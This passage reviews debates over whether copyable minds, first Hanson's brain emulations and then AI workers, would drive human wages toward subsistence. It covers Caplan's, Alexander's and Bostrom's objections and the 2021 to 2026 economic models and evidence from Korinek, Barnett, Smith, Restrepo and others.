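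Another reviewer, Neerav Kingsland, suggested that a taboo against copying oneself might keep wages up. Hanson replied that even if ems broke the taboo only as often as teenagers become pregnant, wages would still fall to a low level.

### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, accepted the central mechanism. He called the Malthusian model a "colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans but thought it fit minds that anyone can copy like software. His claim about humans is right for the past two centuries but too strong for England before 1600.

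Caplan disputed most of the conclusions Hanson drew from this mechanism. One of his ten objections in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016) is that employers would copy the most docile people they could find. In a later post, he argued that most ems would in effect be slaves, because few people would regard them as human and so the law would not protect them. Slave-owners of the past seldom knew how much a slave could do, so harsh quotas led to a lot of wasteful punishment. An em's owner could find out by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, and could then punish any later copy that did less.

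Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016) that slavery has been the exception in history and that pain motivates people only in routine physical work. He argued that the best guide to ems would be the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody gets good work out of them by torture. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not free to quit, built a bomb quickly under threat of execution. Hanson also pointed out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

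History can't settle whether ems would be enslaved, because no slave-owner could copy slaves he had already tested. The outcome matters a great deal to the ems if they can suffer, which Caplan doubts, but it hardly affects wages. In Hanson's growth model, the price of a machine worker's labour falls to the cost of its hardware, whether the worker owns itself and repays a loan or belongs to someone who collects its pay.

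Caplan objected most strongly to the book's forecast that the economy would double every month. Hanson based this partly on how quickly factories can make machines like their own, and partly on the size of earlier jumps in growth. Caplan thought zoning, regulation and scarce resources would slow growth, and that faster growth would meet more such obstacles. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate, and put the chance of monthly doubling, given ems, at one in a million at best. Hanson replied that someone could have made the same argument against the arrival of farming or industry.

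Monthly doubling looks like the weakest part of the book, since it projects a pattern from two previous jumps, but the fall in wages doesn't depend on it. Obstacles to building hardware would keep ems scarce for longer and delay the fall in human wages. If land or energy ran short while hardware stayed cheap, each extra em would add less output and wages would fall sooner.

Caplan's last objection is that humans living off their capital could have it seized. If ems experience millennia in a single human year, even a 0.5% chance of seizure per em generation compounds to about 40% per human year. The calculation is right for about a hundred generations a year, though the 0.5% is only an illustration. Hanson did not dispute it. He had called a secure retirement for humans "a reasonable hope" because ems would rely on the same property laws, but said he could offer few guarantees. Caplan himself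 did not expect a revolt, because he thought ems would be too docile.

### What would competition leave?

Alexander accepted most of the book's economics but worried about what would happen to the ems' minds. Hanson allows that programmers might learn to make small changes to an em's brain, for instance to suppress sexual desire. Alexander expected them to make much larger changes. A stimulant that acted only on the right part of a simulated brain would have no bodily side effects, so employers could keep every worker on it permanently. An employer with access to an em's reward centre could make it want only to do its current task.

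He saw this as a step towards an economy with no people in it. His example is a company that makes car batteries. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and its chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry materials to other automated companies. Each step raises profits, and in the end the economy grows without benefiting anyone.

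Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016) replied that much of what looks like waste is useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who neglect their colleagues often lose out to those who don't. Hanson added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding medical job, was the sort of person an em economy would copy unchanged. This is a good argument about the early em era, when nobody would understand brains well enough to improve on them. Hanson offered no assurance about later periods, and his 1994 paper had already said that its forecasts might no longer hold once people could modify brains substantially.

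Alexander had set out the general argument two years earlier in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In his example, some rats reach an island with plenty of food and have time for art. Their numbers grow until food is short. Rats that give up art to look for food then leave more descendants, until no artists remain, although no rat wanted that. Alexander found the same pattern in arms races and in price wars between employers. He thought four things hold it back: spare resources, physical limits such as the nine months of pregnancy, businesses' need to please workers and customers, and enforceable agreements. Copying would use up the spare resources and remove the limit on births, and machines that replaced workers would weaken the restraint on businesses. His remedy was an AI that shared human values, was far more capable than any rival, and could stop the competition permanently.

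The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion without relying on a benevolent machine. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described two futures in which uncontrolled evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but eliminates everything people care about. In one, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient standard modules until nobody conscious is left. In the other, play and art disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits help a mind multiply.

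Carl Shulman and Bostrom later applied this concern to population. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), they point out that copying could compress many generations of population growth into a fraction of a human lifetime. If people keep making digital minds until the last one earns only just enough to cover what its hardware costs, wages may end up too low for humans to live on. Governments would then need to support people, but a guaranteed income for every mind would be impossible to fund if anyone could create a million more claimants overnight. Shulman and Bostrom have since argued that reproductive freedom has to be adapted for digital minds.

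Hanson's tax would raise money for humans but leave ems at subsistence. Suppose an em costs 10 to run and the government taxes each one 5. Copying then continues until the wage falls to 15, of which the em keeps 10, and human wages don't fall below 15 either. A limit on the number of ems could keep wages well above that running cost for both humans and ems, as long as hardly anyone could evade it. Hanson warns in *The Age of Em* that a poorly enforced limit favours whoever is best at evading it, and he thinks the necessary worldwide control is far beyond present abilities.

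In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson also criticises people who see little value in minds living at subsistence, the level at which nearly all humans lived until a few centuries ago, and who would therefore restrict all reproduction. He thinks they would be accepting cultural drift, whatever harm it did, to avoid strong selection. To him, controlling digital minds tightly enough to keep them servile and stop their cultures from diverging from ours looks much like slavery.

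## Would AI workers push human wages below subsistence? The debate from 2021 to 2026

Hanson's ems were people, and each had a minimum standard of living below which it would refuse to be copied. The debate since 2021 has mostly concerned AI workers, meaning copies of AI systems that are running and doing work a person could do. The company that owns an AI worker keeps whatever the worker earns. The nearest thing to the worker's wage is the rental price of its compute, the hardware and electricity it runs on. Making another copy is profitable as long as the copy earns more than this rental price.

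The economist Anton Korinek (Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*) expresses the change with one extra term in the production function:

Y = A · F(K, L + M)

K is capital, L is the number of human workers and M is the number of machines that can replace them, so machines add to labour as they do in Hanson's growth model. This removes the subsistence floor under human wages. In Malthus's cycle, a wage below subsistence reduced the population until labour was scarce enough for wages to recover. But if a billion people work alongside a trillion AI workers, losing half the people shrinks the workforce by only about 0.05%, and wages hardly rise.

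### The comparison with horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Tractors had first reduced and then ended the horse's role in farming, and he expected machines to do the same to people in production. Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* that 3.25 million horses were at work in England in 1901, and fewer than two million by 1924, after the petrol engine arrived. There was always some wage at which a horse could have kept its job, but that wage no longer paid for its feed. The economist Noah Smith adds, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that feed was getting cheaper. Horses lost their jobs because they needed city land for stables and people's time to look after them, and both were worth more in other uses.

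The comparison with horses fails because people have property and political power. Owners bred fewer horses once the animals stopped being profitable. People own the world's land, companies and computers, and in democracies they elect the governments that tax these things, so a person whose wage falls below the cost of food may still have other income.

The comparison with horses may also understate the demand for human workers. Trammell and Korinek point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that total spending on horses has not approached zero since the car replaced them. People may likewise keep paying humans for childcare, sport and religious services.

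### A workforce that grows with output

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Davidson returned to the feedback from population to ideas that Kremer had modelled. The demographic transition broke that feedback, but AI workers could restore it, since their owners can spend extra output on compute to run more copies and have them do research.

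Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. The estimate assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Some estimates of the brain's speed are up to a thousand times higher, and the highest would reduce the number of virtual researchers to about 10,000.

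Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might produce only a temporary burst of growth, because ideas get harder to find. Automating production as well raises growth much more reliably. They calculate that it raises long-run growth more than tenfold, even if land takes 5% of all income. The effect on wages is still unclear, because faster invention pushes them up while the growing number of AI workers pushes them down.

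### Barnett's argument

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known argument that wages could collapse. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He uses "subsistence" to mean the bare minimum that keeps a person alive, which is lower than the wage at which births equal deaths.

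His argument adds capital to the Malthusian production function. With land written as Z and some illustrative exponents,

Y = A · L^0.6 · K^0.3 · Z^0.1

The wage is again the marginal product of labour, which here equals 0.6 · Y/L. The table shows what happens when AI workers make the workforce a hundred times larger.

| | Wage | Land that an hour's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|
| Workers × 100 | falls 84% | falls 99% |
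| Workers and capital × 100 | falls 37% | falls 99% |
| Workers and capital × 100, technology 58% better | unchanged | falls 99% |

Barnett thinks wages could collapse quickly if AI workers multiply much faster than the factories, roads and other capital they work with. Doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits, while the world's compute routinely doubles every few years. But AI workers could also add to capital and improve technology. If capital keeps pace with the number of workers, wages fall only because the supply of land is fixed, and better technology can make up for that.

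Korinek puts wages in advanced countries at about 20 times subsistence. With the exponents above and no change in technology, wages would fall to subsistence if the workforce grew about 1,800-fold while capital stayed the same. If capital grew in step with the workforce, leaving land as the only fixed input, both would have to grow ten-trillion-fold.

Food could become unaffordable much sooner, because growing it takes land. In all three rows of the table, an hour's work rents only a hundredth as much land as before, and better technology doesn't help, because it raises rents as much as wages. Barnett describes a future in which the owners of AI workers bid up the price of land until people can't feed themselves from their wages. How soon that happens depends on how much land a meal requires. A country could also reserve land for farming.

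Barnett expects invention to keep wages up, perhaps for many years, but not forever. Like Hanson, he argues that growth must eventually run into physical limits. Once invention slows, adding more AI workers lowers wages, and the floor is the energy cost of running an AI worker. That could be far below the cost of keeping a person alive.

He guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds are personal judgements, not results of the formula, and he has already allowed for laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer to deal with people. The argument about physical limits gives the 100-year estimate little support, since a century of 1% growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7. Reaching those limits by 2125 would require AI to speed up invention enormously, which would raise wages in the meantime.

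### How high is the ceiling?

Under full automation, the cost of compute puts a ceiling on wages. If the compute needed to do an accountant's job rents for $3 an hour, no employer will pay a human accountant more than that, unless clients insist on a person. The rent on compute depends on what else people could do with it, so if compute is scarce, the rent and the wage ceiling could be well above the cost of the electricity used.

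Smith builds his case for well-paid human work on this point. In his example, a medical appointment is worth $1,000 if an AI conducts it and $200 if a human does. The same compute could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would forgo $1,000 in value, so the human doctor keeps the job even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much. Economists call this comparative advantage. Total output is highest when everyone does the work for which they give up the least other output.

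Barnett answers that comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not any particular wage. In Smith's own example, if the human appointment were worth $2 instead of $200, the doctor would still keep the job but could not live on the pay.

Smith accepts that the outcome could be bad. His argument requires a shortage that limits AI but not humans. A shortage of compute would do that, but a shortage of energy or land would affect humans too. He thinks compute itself will stay scarce because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. When he reposted the essay two years later, he added that he favoured laws to stop data centres taking too much of the energy and land that people need. He and Barnett therefore disagree more about which resource will run short first than about economics.

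*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a growth model in which a worker earns the value of the compute their work saves. Suppose an AI would need five units of compute to do an hour of accounting, and each unit could add $8 of output elsewhere. A human accountant then earns $40 an hour. If a new algorithm cuts the compute needed for accounting to one unit, the wage falls to $8. But if algorithms improve fivefold in every job at once, each unit of compute does five times as much work and is worth $40, so the accountant still earns $40. In this model, better algorithms lower a person's wage only if the compute needed for their job falls faster than the compute needed for other jobs.

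As compute becomes abundant, the value of each unit falls and then levels off above zero. This contradicts Smith's claim that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit, but it also means wages don't vanish. They stop growing while the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Humans may keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or live performance, but those jobs can't pay more than it would cost to automate them.

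Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they did before, and earn their old wages. As Restrepo acknowledges, the proof fails if anything besides compute and labour is scarce, because the zone would have to outbid AI owners for land and energy. Individual workers' wages can also fall even if total wages don't. For example, accountants lose their scarcity premium at once when an algorithm suddenly automates the last task that only they could do.

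Physical work might take longer to automate than other work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to account for the fact that movement and perception may require much more compute than mathematics. If essential physical tasks cost enough to automate, people keep doing them for a long time and the labour share stays above zero.

### What decides whether wages rise or fall

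Trammell and Korinek compare AI workers to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group. The same pattern holds for AI workers until natural resources run short.

| | AI workers replace people perfectly | People remain slightly different |
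|---|---|---|
| Only labour and capital limit output | wages stagnate | wages rise rapidly |
| Land or another resource also limits output | wages fall towards zero | wages may rise or fall |

The table assumes that technology improves only the machines. Even in the uncertain case at the bottom right, a small difference between people and machines can be enough for wages to rise. With land taking 5% of income, their formula implies that wages rise unless the elasticity of substitution exceeds 20. At that level, a 1% fall in the relative cost of machines leads firms to use about 20% more machines per worker. A lasting preference for human service could keep the elasticity below 20.

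Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. As robots get better at producing things on their own, investors move money into robots and out of the tools and buildings that human workers use. If those tools and buildings earn a third of the income in the part of the economy where people work, wages rise only when technology there improves more than half as fast as the robots do. Restrepo's guarantee doesn't cover this case because his model leaves out such tools and buildings.

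In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell argues that employers may still hire people once a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and that it is a common mistake to assume otherwise. Unless resources are scarce, that kilowatt-hour can produce a great deal, so its price rises and the human wage need not fall. Trammell thinks scarce resources put little downward pressure on wages at present, since they earn only a small share of income. Barnett replied that the post set out almost exactly his own conditions, and that he found them fairly plausible. The mathematics supports both of them, and the remaining dispute is over how soon resources will matter and how closely machines will come to replace people.

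### Living without wages

A collapse in wages would not necessarily make people poor, as Barnett said in his original article. He and his co-founders at Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, have since argued this at length in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They expect people to live well on investments and government payments, and point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

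Barnett and colleagues also argue that even small savings would probably be enough for a comfortable retirement. At a 5% return, $50,000 brings in $2,500 a year, so returns or asset prices would have to rise many times over. Models of full automation do predict high returns, but people with no savings would gain nothing from them. Barnett and colleagues concede that these people might lead dreary lives or even starve, but they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, where social spending has grown from under 10% of GDP to between 15 and 35% over the past century.

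That trend comes from a period in which employers needed workers, who could strike, and governments raised much of their revenue from wages. Full automation would reduce both the need for workers and the revenue from wages. The comparison with Qatar is also less reassuring for people elsewhere, because the migrants who do most of the work there can't claim most of the benefits. Citizens of a country that owns little compute might have as little claim on the wealth as those migrants, and no wages. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns, but that would help only people whose government controls some compute.

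### Evidence from 2026

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by an institute of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed recent projection. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32% higher than without AI, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a whole earn almost the same as they would have without AI, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than without AI and nearly 18% of them are unemployed, but wages in other occupations are 34% higher.

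The result depends heavily on how quickly investors add capital, as in Barnett's argument about the short run. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% below its path without AI if capital responds weakly to higher returns, and 30% above it if capital is available without limit at the usual return.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the income of cognitive workers would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, and they find no precedent for transfers that large. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks this is too pessimistic, because over ten years many accountants would retire and young people would train for other jobs. The scenario can't settle the long-run question because it stops at 2030, leaves out advances in robotics, and allows displaced workers to move into jobs that AI can't do, which would not exist under full automation.

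A falling labour share also does not show that wages are about to fall. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the American share reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. But *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which may use a different measure, reports that the share had already fallen from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, before the current AI boom. That paper estimates that further automation would lower the share again and still raise average wages.

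There is better evidence on how fast the number of AI workers could grow. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. At that pace it would grow a thousandfold in about four and a half years, although Epoch expects growth to slow. Railways and housing can't grow nearly as fast, and Barnett's quick collapse requires them to lag far behind the number of AI workers. But the estimate measures how many agents the chips could run, not how many human jobs those agents could do.

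Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This may be an early sign of AI replacing beginners, but it concerns one age group in some occupations, and a fall in hiring is not the same as a fall in the value of an hour's work. Strong wages would not be conclusive either, because they could still fall later. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2024 simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise until automation is nearly complete and then drop to a low level. How low they drop depends on a choice in the calculation that today's data can't settle.
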